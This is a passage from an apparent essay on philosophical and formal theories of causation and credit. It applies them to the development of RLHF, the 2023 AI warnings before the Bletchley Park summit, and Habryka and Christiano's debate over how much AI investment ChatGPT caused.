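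The history of RLHF has both kinds of backup. Schulman, if he was the backup, resembles the supervisor, because he would have started only if nobody else had done the work. DeepMind and Anthropic resemble Billy, because they were already training models with RLHF when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### Can INUS conditions tell a cause from its backup?

Mackie's account of the house fire looks better suited to these cases, because its test is whether a condition belongs to a sufficient set, not what would have happened without it. But Mackie did not use it this way. Strevens (2007), in *Mackie Remixed*, discusses Mackie's example of Smith and Jones, who commit a crime that their boss would otherwise have sent other men to commit. Mackie accepted that their actions did not cause the crime to be committed. He allowed only that they were a "producing" cause, meaning that they affected exactly how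 the crime happened. Strevens points out that this concedes little, because almost anything that physically influences an event affects exactly how it happens, including the gravitational pull of a heavy bystander.

Strevens argues that Mackie gave up too soon. In his version, a prince breaks a jar with a cannonball while the sultan's mother waits with another in case he misses. The prince's throw, the position of the jar, the clear path between them and the laws of physics together guarantee that the jar breaks. Without the throw, the other conditions don't guarantee this, so the throw is a necessary part of a sufficient set. Adding the mother's readiness to the set makes the throw redundant, but Strevens replies that a cause has to be necessary to only one sufficient set, and the throw is necessary to the set that leaves out her readiness.

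Strevens excludes the backup by requiring every condition in a set to be true. Suppose the mother throws just after the prince, with perfect aim. Her throw would guarantee the breaking only if the jar were still in place when her ball arrived, and that condition is false.

By the same reasoning, OpenAI's team was a cause of the public getting an RLHF-trained chatbot in 2022. The team's method, a capable language model, people to compare answers and the decision to release a chatbot were among the conditions that actually held and were together enough to produce that outcome. A set of conditions built around Schulman would have to include him developing RLHF without the earlier work, which didn't happen. One built around Anthropic would have to include a 2022 release of its assistant, but Anthropic waited until 2023.

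Strevens admits that Mackie's account has another weakness. Suppose a sultan has horns sounded simultaneously on both sides of the Bosphorus, and the soldiers on each side assemble when they hear theirs. Whenever the European horn sounds, the soldiers in Asia assemble, so by Mackie's definition the European horn causes them to assemble, even though they can't hear it. Strevens solves this by requiring each condition in the set to describe a real influence on the outcome. A historian using his version therefore has to know already who influenced whom, from evidence such as Christiano's account of who worked on each project and where they went next.

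### Holding the backup still

The most influential definition of causation in computer science comes from Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. It represents a situation as a set of variables, with equations stating how each depends on the others. Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, set out the latest version, known as the modified definition. An event X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

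1. X = x and the outcome both happened.
2. There is some set of other variables W such that, if we keep W at its actual values and change X, the outcome does not happen.
3. X contains nothing unnecessary, so that no part of it would meet the second condition alone.

If W is empty, the second condition is the simple counterfactual test. The definition therefore lets us apply that test while holding some of the facts fixed.

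For RLHF, let O be 1 if OpenAI's safety team works on the method and R be 1 if a rival team is ready to develop it. D is 1 if OpenAI's team delivers the method, and B is 1 if the rival does. C is 1 if the public gets a chatbot trained with it. The equations have the same form as those that Halpern and Pass use for Suzy and Billy:

- D = O
- B = 1 if R = 1 and D = 0
- C = 1 if D = 1 or B = 1

| Case | O | R | D | B | C |
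|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Without OpenAI's team | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Without OpenAI's team, holding B at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Without the rival | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Removing OpenAI's team does not change the outcome, because the rival delivers the method instead. But the rival did not in fact deliver it, so the definition allows us to hold B at 0. Removing the team then means there is no chatbot, so the team is a cause. The rival is not a cause, because the outcome would depend on it only if OpenAI's team had not delivered the method, and it had.

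Holding B at 0 describes an odd situation in which a rival is ready, nobody is ahead of it, and it still produces nothing. Halpern and Pass admit that this can look ad hoc, but defend it with the example of a bank whose loan decisions depend on an applicant's gender both through salary and through prejudice about who repays. To find the effect of gender through salary alone, we hold the prejudice at its actual level. Similarly, holding B at 0 isolates the route by which the method actually reached the public.

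The answer depends on which variables we include. If we leave out D and B, the equations show only that the chatbot appears if either team is at work. The definition then counts the two teams together as the cause, and neither team alone. We have to include the facts about who delivered the method in the equations for the definition to use them.

### Definitions that still compete

Philosophers and computer scientists have not agreed on a definition of "cause". Halpern and Pass want theirs to use no equations. In their new version, A is a cause of B if, for some true statement C, B would have been false had A been false and C still true. This lets them treat beliefs as causes, which would be useful to anyone assigning credit to ideas.

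Beckers examines seven definitions of causation that Holger Andreas and Mario Günther have published since 2020. They sort these into competing types. One type is based on what would have happened without the cause. Another starts from a description that leaves open whether either event occurred, and the test is whether adding the cause brings about the effect. A third, closer to Mackie's, is based on a minimal sufficient set. Beckers proves that Andreas and Günther's latest definition can be written in all three ways, and that the versions agree on every case their framework can describe. Disputes about the right type of definition may therefore matter less than they appear to.

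The remaining disagreements are about particular cases. In one, an engineer flips a switch that sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin, and the train arrives exactly when it would have anyway. Most philosophers deny that flipping the switch caused the arrival, but almost all of them count the trainee's shot as a cause of the death. The equations for the two stories differ only in a variable for the supervisor's intention.

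Andreas and Günther's recent definitions distinguish the stories by whether the backup was abnormal. We may disregard the supervisor because planning to kill someone violates a norm. Beckers objects with a sequel in which the victim survives and a trainee surgeon operates successfully, with a senior surgeon ready to step in. That readiness is normal, so on these definitions the trainee did not save the victim's life. The same reasoning would count against OpenAI's team, since companies normally want their products to follow instructions. It seems wrong for the team's status as a cause to depend on whether its rivals were behaving normally.

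*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) replaces the yes-or-no answer with a score. It builds on Halpern's test, which checks whether the outcome depends on the cause under any choice of facts to hold fixed. The score is an average over many such choices. The paper compares two people who drop a lit match. One is beside a fuel pump. The other is two hundred feet away, and the match sets fire to the tail of a passing squirrel, which runs to the petrol station. Halpern's definition counts both people as causes of the resulting fire, but the second person's score can be lower because the circumstances were so unlikely.

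Urbaniak and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the score is above zero exactly when there is a cause under Halpern's definition. The size of the score depends partly on weights the analyst chooses. Using such scores to divide credit for RLHF would give a split that is a matter of convention, because two analysts could accept the same history and still choose different weights.

### Credit as time gained

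Most of these definitions agree that a preempting cause is still a cause, but none of them measures how much sooner the outcome happened because of it. The trainee was the cause of the death even if the supervisor would have fired a second later. When the backup would have produced much the same thing at a later date, a natural measure of the difference is

credit = benefit per month × months gained

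where the months run from the date the outcome happened to the date it would have happened otherwise. Christiano suggested something similar to Habryka when he proposed measuring how many dollars of investment had moved how far forward in time.

Suppose that having RLHF is worth 10 units a month. The figures below are invented.

| What would have happened without the team | Months gained | Credit |
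|---|---|---|
| A backup arrives 3 months later | 3 | 30 |
| A backup arrives 24 months later | 24 | 240 |
| An 80 per cent chance of the 3-month backup and a 20 per cent chance of the 24-month one | 7.2 on average | 72 |
| A backup arrives 3 months later, but its method is worth only 8 units a month for the next 24 months | 3 | 78 |

OpenAI's team is the cause in exactly the same sense in every row, but its credit in the second row is eight times its credit in the first. Uncertainty about the backup also has a large effect. In the third row, even somebody who is fairly confident that a rival was close behind should give the team more than twice the credit it gets in the first row, because a small chance of a long delay adds a lot to the average. In the last row, the team gets credit for quality as well as speed. Christiano made this kind of claim for RLHF, which he considered cleaner and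 more flexible than the improvised methods companies might otherwise have used.

If both backups exist, only the nearer one affects the team's credit, which is 30. The rival three months behind gets nothing, since removing it would not have changed what happened. If neither the team nor this rival had existed, the method would have arrived 24 months later, at a loss of 240 units. The remaining 210 units are interaction. They would be lost only if both were absent, and the dates do not determine how to divide them between the two.

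The formula applies to harm as well as benefit, and anyone using it must assume the same delay for both. One commenter told Christiano that if RLHF was inevitable, his work on it must have been roughly neutral. Habryka recalled that in arguments over the previous two years, defenders of the work had instead said that it might well not happen without them, and that it would do little to help companies sell AI. If ChatGPT proved them wrong about sales, they could not then excuse the harm by calling RLHF inevitable.

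Christiano can answer this with a single delay, because having the method for a month was more useful in some years than in others. He said his team had worked on RLHF before it was commercially important, and that others would have worked on it once it was. If so, most of the months gained came when the method was useful for safety research but hardly affected anyone's profits.

He also explained why those early months may have been worth less than he had hoped. He had wanted RLHF in place so that researchers could move on to more ambitious methods, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. Most of this work turned out to need much larger models than he expected. He called this the most compelling argument against the project's impact, since researchers could have worked on other things while waiting for someone else to develop RLHF.

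Christiano's "wild" guess about the harm was that his work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 had brought powerful AI a few days closer. Habryka thought the harm was much greater because of the investment that followed ChatGPT. The number of months is also hard to estimate because the method may have affected its own backups. Amodei has said OpenAI made its language models larger because the earlier ones were not smart enough for RLHF. If so, without Christiano's project the larger models might also have come later, and Schulman would have had less reason to turn to language models when he did.

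### Would companies have studied interpretability anyway?

A similar dispute arose in 2026 over interpretability, research into how AI models work internally. It followed the essay *The AI people have been right a lot* (Matthews, 2026). Matthews, a former journalist, had dismissed worries about AI risk in 2015 and now thought he had been wrong. In 2015 he had also met Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic. Matthews credits Olah with more or less founding mechanistic interpretability, the branch of the field that tries to work out the steps of a model's computation.

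A commenter named Henry accepted that the AI safety community had predicted the technology's progress well, but doubted that the community had made much difference. He thought AI companies would probably have studied interpretability anyway, because customers do not want a "black box". He also doubted that the research had achieved much. These doubts apply to two terms in the formula, the months gained and the benefit per month.

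The first replies addressed only the benefit. One person cited an experiment in which teams of researchers tried to discover a hidden objective trained into a model. Three teams had access to the model's internals and training data, and a fourth, which could only send it questions, failed. Henry objected that the test was artificial. Another commenter pointed out that even if interpretability works, that isn't evidence that the safety community made it happen sooner.

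A better reply compared companies, since those that sell similar products should do similar amounts of interpretability research if customer demand is enough to drive it. One commenter counted citations to each company's recent interpretability papers and compared the counts with the companies' scores from AI Lab Watch, a website that rates AI companies on safety. Anthropic and Google DeepMind came out ahead of OpenAI, and all three were far ahead of the rest. The commenter admitted that the search was crude and that Anthropic's way of publishing its papers affected its count.

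This is some evidence that safety motives mattered, but there are other explanations. The leading companies may have more money for all kinds of research. A company can also rely on the work its competitors publish, so a low count does not show that it would have done nothing without them. The ratings may also be partly circular, if publishing safety research raises a company's score.

People's stated reasons help a little. Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, has written that he wants to understand AI systems before they become overwhelmingly powerful. This safety motive explains why Anthropic started before customers could have been asking for the results, but we can't infer from it when a company without that motive would have begun.

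Commercial pressure was probably a weaker backup cause for interpretability than for RLHF. A chatbot that ignores instructions is a bad product, so a company that sells one has to fix it, and human ratings are an obvious place to start. But a customer who dislikes black boxes might be satisfied with test results or a written explanation of each answer, neither of which requires understanding the model's internal workings. Without the safety community, companies would probably still have produced something called interpretability, but it might not have been the kind that Olah worked on.

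Henry's argument also treats the companies as separate from the safety community, whose influence he doubts. Anthropic is one of the leaders in this research, and several of its founders came from OpenAI's safety work, so it cannot count as an independent backup for that community, just as it could not for Christiano's team.

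## The warnings of 2023 and the British AI summit: more causes than were needed

On 1 and 2 November 2023, the British government held the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration there about the risks of advanced AI. Several groups of prominent people had warned of those risks earlier in the year, and each group can plausibly claim some credit for the summit. All these warnings reached the public, whereas the rival teams that might have developed RLHF never needed to do so. If fewer warnings would have been enough to make the government act, the summit depended on some of them being made, but not on any particular one.

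### What came before what

On 29 March 2023 Rishi Sunak's government published a white paper that promised a "pro-innovation" approach to regulating AI. Ten weeks later it announced a summit on the dangers of AI. The table lists the main events before the announcement and, for each event, the decisions it came too late to cause.

| Date | Event | Too late to have caused |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | – |
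| 13 March 2023 | The government announces a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT | – |
| 22 March | The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, publishes a letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models | The plan for the taskforce |
| 13 April | The investor Ian Hogarth warns in the Financial Times of a race to "God-like AI" | The plan for the taskforce |
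| 24 April | The government gives the taskforce its first £100 million | – |
| 1 May | News breaks that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, has left Google so that he can speak freely about the dangers | The taskforce or its funding |
| 24 May | Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street | The taskforce or its funding |
| 30 May | The Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, publishes a one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction from AI | The taskforce, its funding or the Downing Street meeting |
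| 7 June | The government announces the summit | – |

The dates rule out some popular claims. Neither the pause letter nor Hinton can have given the government the idea of a taskforce, although the letter might have affected how much money the taskforce received. Hogarth became its chairman later in June, so his essay could have helped bring about the summit but his appointment could not.

All five warnings (the letter, the essay, Hinton's departure, the meeting and the statement) came before the government announced the summit. But the government must have made the decision earlier, and the extinction statement came only eight days before the announcement. The announcement mentioned both the experts' warning of the previous week and the Downing Street meeting, but this is weak evidence about the decision, because a press officer can add a reason that arose after the minister had made up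 his mind. Sunak's response to the statement suggests that he was already considering international action, since he said he had discussed AI with other leaders at the G7 summit, which had ended nine days before the statement.

The warnings also came partly from the same people. Hinton signed the extinction statement, as did Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the three company heads Sunak had met six days earlier. The government's record of their meeting lists existential threats among the risks they discussed. Sunak may therefore have learned little from the statement that he had not already heard from them in person.

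### Zero each, everything together

Suppose any two of the five warnings would have persuaded the government to hold the summit. This number is invented, and nobody outside the government knows the real one. If we remove the pause letter, four warnings remain and the summit still takes place. The same is true of the others, so each warning has a counterfactual contribution of zero, even though the summit would not take place if we removed all five.

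This is overdetermination, in which several causes all operate and the outcome would have occurred even if any one of them had been absent. It differs from preemption, in which the backup never produces the outcome. In the case of RLHF, we could rule out John Schulman as a cause because he had not developed the method independently. We cannot use similar reasoning to rule out a warning that Sunak heard before he decided to hold the summit. If he had already decided by 30 May, the extinction statement came too late to be a cause, as Billy's rock did.

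At OpenAI's founding, removing one cause at a time gave contributions that added up to six times the outcome. The same method gives contributions that add up to zero here, because the other warnings can replace whichever one is removed.

An earlier cause can avoid this problem. If nobody would have issued these warnings in 2023 without ChatGPT, then removing ChatGPT removes all five, and its counterfactual contribution is the entire summit. It would be odd to conclude that OpenAI deserves all the credit for the summit and Hinton none, when the difference arises only because there were other warnings besides Hinton's. Similarly, if the attention given to the pause letter encouraged later warnings, removing the letter might also remove some of them, and its contribution could be greater than zero.

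### The lawyers' test

Courts face the same problem when two fires merge and destroy a house that either would have destroyed alone. Their usual "but for" test is the simple counterfactual test that failed in the trainee assassin case. Wright and Puppe (2016) point out in *Causation* that this test implies that neither fire was a cause.

One way to rescue the test is to describe the damage in more detail, as destruction by two merged fires, which would not have happened without both. Wright and Puppe object, much as Strevens did to Mackie's "producing" causes, that almost anything could then count as a cause, including the hat an injured man was wearing. Someone could similarly describe the outcome of 2023 as "a summit that followed Hinton's resignation". The resignation would then be necessary for the outcome even if it had no influence on Sunak.

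Their own test counts a condition as a cause if it was a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions that actually held. Wright, a legal scholar, named this the NESS test in 1985, developing an idea from H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré's *Causation in the Law*. It is closely related to Mackie's INUS condition. One of their examples has the same structure as the summit: three people vote for a proposal that needs only two votes. To show that the first vote was a cause, we put it in a set with the second and leave out the third, without having to imagine that the third person stayed at home.

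If any two of the five warnings were enough, the pause letter and Hinton's departure form a sufficient set, together with background conditions such as a prime minister who wanted to host a summit. Removing either warning would make that set insufficient, so both were causes. The five warnings form ten such pairs, and each warning belongs to four of them. By this test, all five therefore helped to cause the summit, which is a sensible result.

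Wright and Puppe disagree about how to treat unequal causes. Suppose a proposal needs two votes to pass, and one person casts two votes for it while another casts one. The first person's votes were enough alone. Wright still counts the second person as a cause, because we can describe the first as having cast "at least one" vote, and under that description the second person's vote is needed to reach two. Puppe does not allow this description. If meeting the company heads would have persuaded Sunak by itself, while Hinton's departure would have taken him only halfway, Hinton is a cause of the summit under Wright's version but not under Puppe's.

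Judges often assign responsibility without measuring how much each cause contributed. In *Corey v. Havener*, a Massachusetts case from 1902, two motorcycles frightened a horse. According to Wright and Puppe, probably no one could have proved how much each motorcycle mattered, but the court required only that the defendant had contributed to the injury. It would also be reasonable to credit each warning that contributed to a prime minister's alarm.

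The test establishes whether something was a cause, but lawyers need further principles to decide who pays. Wright (2021), in *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes*, treats natural causation, legal responsibility and final liability as separate issues. Even if all five warnings are shown to be causes, the test provides no basis for assigning any of them a particular share of the credit.

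### Crediting the group

Derek Parfit thought it was a mistake even to look for shares. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagines a hundred miners trapped by rising water. Four people standing on a platform are heavy enough to lift them out. Four are ready, and I could join them or go elsewhere and save ten other people alone. The miners will live whether or not I join. But if all five rescuers share the credit equally, I get credit for twenty lives by joining and only ten by going elsewhere, so if I follow my share, ten people die for no reason.

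Parfit concluded that an act benefits people only if they would have been worse off without it. When five people stand on the platform, none of them benefits the miners in this sense, although the miners would have drowned if everyone had stayed away. He therefore added that an act that benefits nobody by itself can still be what someone ought to do, because it belongs to a set of acts that together benefit people. Likewise, two gunmen who each fire a fatal shot at the same moment act wrongly because together they kill their victim.

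A group must not include everybody who was nearby. Parfit first defined the group as the smallest set of people who could have prevented the benefit by all acting differently. This excludes Fred Astaire from a murder in which he played no part. But it does not identify a single group of rescuers when five people stand on the platform. The rescue fails if any two of them leave, so ten different pairs fit the definition.

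The summit has the same problem. If any two of the five warnings were enough to bring it about, we have to remove four to prevent it, and there are five ways to choose those four. The modified definition of causation applied earlier to RLHF, which holds other facts fixed only at their actual values, also counts each group of four as a cause, but no single warning. Under the lawyers' test, the causes are pairs, because the criterion is whether the warnings would have been enough to produce the summit, not whether removing them would have prevented it.

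Parfit's later discussion of overdetermination is more useful to somebody deciding whether to issue a warning. In his example, a thousand people have each poured a pint of water into a cart for wounded men, and the cart is full when you arrive with another pint. If you pour it in, you become one of the group who together help the men, because they would now have drunk just as much without any one person's pint, yours included. But you have no reason to pour it in if you know that the cart is full. By the same argument, a sixth group could have had no reason to warn Sunak if it knew that he had already decided, but the earlier groups acted well if they had good reason to think more warnings were needed.

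Other philosophers have questioned Parfit's appeal to the group. *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004) discusses two of them. Frank Jackson argued that consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, may consider only the effects of each particular act, which Parfit called a mistake. Ben Eggleston agreed with Parfit that this is a mistake but thought Parfit's argument made mere participation morally important, which conflicts with Parfit's reasons for rejecting shares of the total. Eggleston's objection is serious for anyone who wants to assign credit. If members earn credit for belonging to the group even when they make no difference, we need to know how much, and Parfit has already rejected the obvious answer, a share of the total.

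### Measuring the distance to a decisive vote

Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, do provide a number for each member. In their main example, a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0. No single vote made a difference, but if five of the other voters had switched sides, the result would have been 6 to 5 and each remaining supporter's vote would have been decisive. They define a cause's degree of responsibility as

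1 / (N + 1)

where N is the smallest number of changes needed to make the outcome depend on that cause. In the 11–0 election N is 5, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 election N is 0 and each winning voter's degree is 1. Something that is not a cause has a degree of 0. Their definition of a cause is an earlier version of the one used for RLHF, and it allows us to change other facts as well as hold them still.

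The pause letter becomes decisive for the summit when exactly one other warning remains. All five warnings occurred, so we have to remove three of the other four. N is therefore 3, and the letter's degree of responsibility is 1/4. Each of the other warnings has the same degree, so the five add up to 5/4. The table shows how these figures change with the number of warnings needed.

| Warnings needed | Counterfactual contribution of each | Degree of responsibility of each | Sum of the five degrees |
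|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/4 | 5/4 |
| 3 | 0 | 1/3 | 5/3 |
| 4 | 0 | 1/2 | 5/2 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

A warning's counterfactual contribution is zero unless every warning is needed, in which case it is the whole summit. The degree of responsibility rises gradually, which better matches the intuition that a warning matters more when there are fewer to spare. But the degrees sum to 1 only in the first row. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (Baier, Funke and colleagues, 2021) describes responsibility as measuring the fraction of an effect attributable to an agent. Fractions of one summit cannot add up to 5/4, so Chockler and Halpern's degrees must measure something else. According to *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), the degree of responsibility does not behave like a probability either, although it always lies between 0 and 1.

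Chockler and Halpern suggest that engineers could also use their measure to check how well a system would survive failures. If a component has a degree of responsibility of 1/3, the system can lose any two such components and still work. Similarly, a degree of 1/4 means that the summit would still have happened if any three of the warnings had been missing. The degrees measure this redundancy, and dividing each by 5/4 to make them sum to 1 would add a rule that has no basis in the facts.

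The pause letter's degree of responsibility also depends on how we count the warnings. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei took part in both the Downing Street meeting and the extinction statement, so a historian might treat these as a single warning from the companies. Since it combines two of the original five, it would be enough on its own to produce the summit. The letter then becomes decisive after only two changes, removing the combined warning and one of the other two. Its degree of responsibility rises from 1/4 to 1/3, even though neither the letter nor its influence on Sunak has changed.

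Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, combine the two approaches. They first identify the smallest groups that could have prevented the outcome, much as Parfit did, and then use a separate rule to divide responsibility among the members. Their procedure makes it easy to see that the causal facts about what each person could have prevented determine the groups, but not how responsibility is divided within them.

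### Before anyone knew how many were needed

In March 2023 the organisers of the pause letter did not know how many warnings the government would need, or that Hinton would resign about six weeks later. The letter may have made no difference, but when they were deciding whether to publish it, there was some chance that it would be decisive. The letter's expected contribution is that chance multiplied by the value of the summit.

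Suppose an organiser knows that four other warnings will appear and thinks the number needed for a summit is equally likely to be anything from one to ten. Her warning is decisive only if exactly five are needed, which has a one-in-ten chance. The same is true of each of the other four. The five expected contributions add up to one half, which is also the probability that five warnings will be enough. The causes are additive in expectation because each extra warning raises the chance of a summit by the same 10 percentage points.

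This neat result depends on giving every number the same probability. If the organiser knew that two warnings were needed but did not know how many others would appear, the answer would depend on what she expected of them. Her warning is decisive if exactly one of the other four appears. If each has a probability p of appearing, the chance of this is

4p(1 − p)³

Her chance of being decisive is 25 per cent when p is 0.5, but less than half of 1 per cent when p is 0.9, because the government will then almost certainly have enough warnings without hers. The organisers of a letter in March could therefore have had a much better reason to act than somebody who planned the same letter in late May.

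Even a tiny chance of making a difference can justify acting if the stakes are large enough. Parfit's example is an American presidential election in which, by one estimate, a voter in a large, closely contested state has a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of deciding the result. There were about 200 million Americans when he wrote. If the better candidate's victory would benefit them by an average of b, the expected benefit of voting is 200 million × b ÷ 100 million, or 2b. Voting is worthwhile if 2b is greater than the burden on the voter.

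For people who are uncertain, Chockler and Halpern define a degree of blame, which is the average degree of responsibility over all the situations a person thinks possible. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one has live bullets and none of them knows who it is. The man with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, yet all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. For the organiser who thinks that anything from one to ten warnings may be needed, this average is about 0.23, more than twice her chance of being decisive. It is higher because her warning has some responsibility even in cases where the summit would have happened without it.

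Expected contributions are the right guide before acting, but they do not measure what a warning actually did. If records later show that two warnings were needed and five appeared, the pause letter's actual contribution was zero, though its organisers may still have made an excellent decision.

### Why the average misleads funders

A funder who divides the summit's value by the cost of the campaigns could overestimate the return on another warning. Suppose the summit was worth 100 units, the five warnings cost £1 million each, and only two were needed. The average return is 20 units per £1 million, but no warning added 20 units. The first added nothing by itself, the second added 100, and the other three added nothing.

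Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, call this reasoning "myopic marginalism". They criticise charity evaluators for assuming that the next donation will do about as much good as past donations, on average or most recently. The assumption works for mosquito nets, because one more net protects roughly as many people as the last. It fails when benefits come in large steps rather than gradually. Their example is a farmer trying to move a rock that takes two people to shift. She fails alone and concludes that a second worker would make no difference. A funder who paid for one warning, saw no response and gave up would make the same mistake.

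Social change often works this way. Côté and Steuwer cite foot-binding in China, which lasted a thousand years and ended within a generation once enough families stopped. Money spent just before such a tipping point can do enormous good, while the same amount spent much earlier may seem wasted.

Their criticism is right about anyone who knows that benefits are lumpy and uses the average anyway, but it has less force against a funder who has no idea where the threshold is. The organiser's calculation showed that if every threshold is equally likely, each warning has the same expected value, so the average is a fair guide before the event. Côté and Steuwer would not be satisfied with this, because they think that knowing only that a tipping point lies somewhere between one person and everybody is too little to base estimates on. They also think that looking at similar past cases seldom helps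 much. Here, there had been no previous global summit on AI safety from which to estimate how many warnings it takes to bring one about.

### What the records would have to show

The most useful record would show when Sunak made his decision. If he approved the summit on 20 May, neither the Downing Street meeting nor the extinction statement can have caused the decision, though both could have affected the guest list or the agenda. If he approved it on 1 June, all five warnings remain possible causes.

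Briefing papers could then show which candidates were causes. For Wright, information contributed to a decision if the person considered it and it counted in favour. Puppe doubts that causal laws govern human decisions, but she reaches the same result by asking whether the person accepted the information as a reason, even if there were others. If officials wrote a note citing Hinton's departure as grounds for a summit, and Sunak read and accepted it, that would be enough to make Hinton a cause.

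To show whether Hinton's warning was needed, historians would have to find evidence of what the government would have done with fewer warnings. The best evidence would be a proposal that Sunak had rejected or postponed. If officials suggested a summit in early May and he agreed only after the extinction statement, that would be some evidence that the earlier warnings were insufficient. It would be weaker because Sunak was also preparing for a June visit to Washington, where he wanted to present Britain as a leader on AI, and this could also explain why he changed his mind. Evidence that the summit was overdetermined might be that he approved it after the first two or three warnings, and that officials continued planning without treating the later ones as conditions for going ahead.

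Sunak could have decided to hold a summit weeks before he announced it, because governments must first consult allies, find money and choose a moment. The lack of an announcement before 30 May is therefore weak evidence that the first four warnings were not enough and that the fifth was decisive.

The public warnings were available to every government, but only Britain responded by calling this summit. The warnings therefore cannot have been sufficient on their own. Something particular to Britain must also have contributed, such as Sunak's interest in technology or his wish for Britain to have a larger role in the world after Brexit. Any sufficient set of causes must therefore include people and institutions as well as the ideas in the warnings. British government departments normally transfer their records to the National Archives after 20 years, so the papers on Sunak's decision may not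 be public until about 2043.

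## ChatGPT and the ten-billion-dollar estimate: shares of variation are not shares of credit

Investment in AI is measured in dollars, so it may look easier to divide among its causes than a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a government holds a summit. In early 2023 Oliver Habryka and Paul Christiano tried to estimate how much of that investment ChatGPT had caused. They were already arguing about RLHF in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, which Christiano had published on 25 January, and the argument soon extended to whether the effects of different causes have to add up to any particular total.

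### How much investment did ChatGPT cause?

Habryka estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in making AI more capable, on top of any effect GPT-3 had already had. He thought ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft and raised the value of OpenAI.

Christiano thought this was far too much for one product. Many other things affected investment, including the existence of OpenAI, the decisions of Google's leaders, Microsoft's willingness to fund OpenAI and how surprisingly well the transformer, the design behind modern language models, worked. Christiano argued that if Habryka credited all of them as generously, their effects would add up to much more than the total variation in investment, when they should sum to 100 per cent of it, "not 100000%".

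He asked Habryka how much investment there would be in 2023 and how much that figure could vary. Habryka guessed $200 billion to $500 billion, with about $100 billion going to new companies and the rest spent inside large ones such as Google and Microsoft. He thought the total varied by about 50 per cent between years, and that about half of this variation depended on how well AI products did. By these estimates, product performance accounted for $50 billion to $125 billion of the variation. ChatGPT's $10 billion was between 8 and 20 per cent of this, which seemed reasonable to Habryka for by far the biggest AI product of recent years.

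Another commenter thought these totals were too high. A company that invested $50 billion in a year would have to hire about 55,000 people, assuming an average salary of $300,000 and two dollars of equipment for every dollar of pay. The largest technology companies employed only 100,000 to 200,000 people each. The commenter guessed about $50 billion for all the major companies together.

Christiano had been thinking of a narrower kind of investment and gave no total of his own, but after seeing Habryka's range he said he would probably agree that ChatGPT had added $10 billion to total investment, an increase of 2 to 5 per cent. He guessed that an increase of that size would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. Overall, he thought that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks.

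Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. He expected more of the extra money to go directly towards AGI, and guessed that this made it three to five times as important as other spending on AI. Applying his multiplier to Christiano's one or two weeks gives 3 to 10 weeks, so this guess accounts for much of the gap. Habryka also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made an enormous difference to the race between companies, which raised his average further.

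### Why a hundred causes can each move investment by $10 billion

Christiano then corrected his own objection, pointing out that shares of variance add up to 100 per cent but effect sizes do not. If investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion, a hundred causes could each move it by $10 billion.

Variance measures how spread out a set of numbers is. To calculate it, we find how far each number is from the average, square these distances and take the average of the squares. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so it is in the original units, in this case dollars.

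Suppose that two products are each equally likely to raise investment by $10 billion or lower it by $10 billion, and that the success of one has no bearing on the success of the other. Each has a variance of 10², or 100. Together they raise investment by $20 billion a quarter of the time, lower it by $20 billion a quarter of the time and cancel out the other half. The variance of their joint effect is therefore

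(20² + 0² + 0² + 20²) / 4 = 200

which is the sum of the two variances. But the standard deviation is only about $14 billion, because the products often pull in opposite directions.

A hundred causes like these have a combined variance of 100 × 100 = 10,000 and a standard deviation of $100 billion. Each cause can move investment by a tenth of the standard deviation while accounting for a hundredth of the variance. Their separate effects sum to $1,000 billion, twice Habryka's highest estimate of all investment in AI that year.

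Habryka admitted that he had also made a slight mistake in his calculation. If his figure of $50 billion to $125 billion was a standard deviation, $10 billion was 8 to 20 per cent of it. Squaring those percentages gives ChatGPT's share of the variance, which is much smaller, at 0.6 to 4 per cent.

In Christiano's example, $10 billion is also a distance from the average. A product that can either raise or lower investment by $10 billion makes a difference of $20 billion between success and failure. For a cause that is either present or absent, the variance is

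p(1 − p)d²

where p is the probability that it is present and d is the difference it makes. If d is $10 billion and p is one half, the variance is 25, so 400 such causes would fit within the standard deviation of $100 billion. If p is 0.99, the variance is only about 1. Something that was almost certain to happen accounts for almost none of the variance, even though investment would have been $10 billion lower without it.

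### When causes move together

Christiano's correction works only if the causes are independent. In general, the variance of the joint effect of two causes X and Y is

Var(X + Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) + 2Cov(X, Y)

The last term, the covariance, is positive when X and Y tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high while the other is low. It is zero when the causes are independent.

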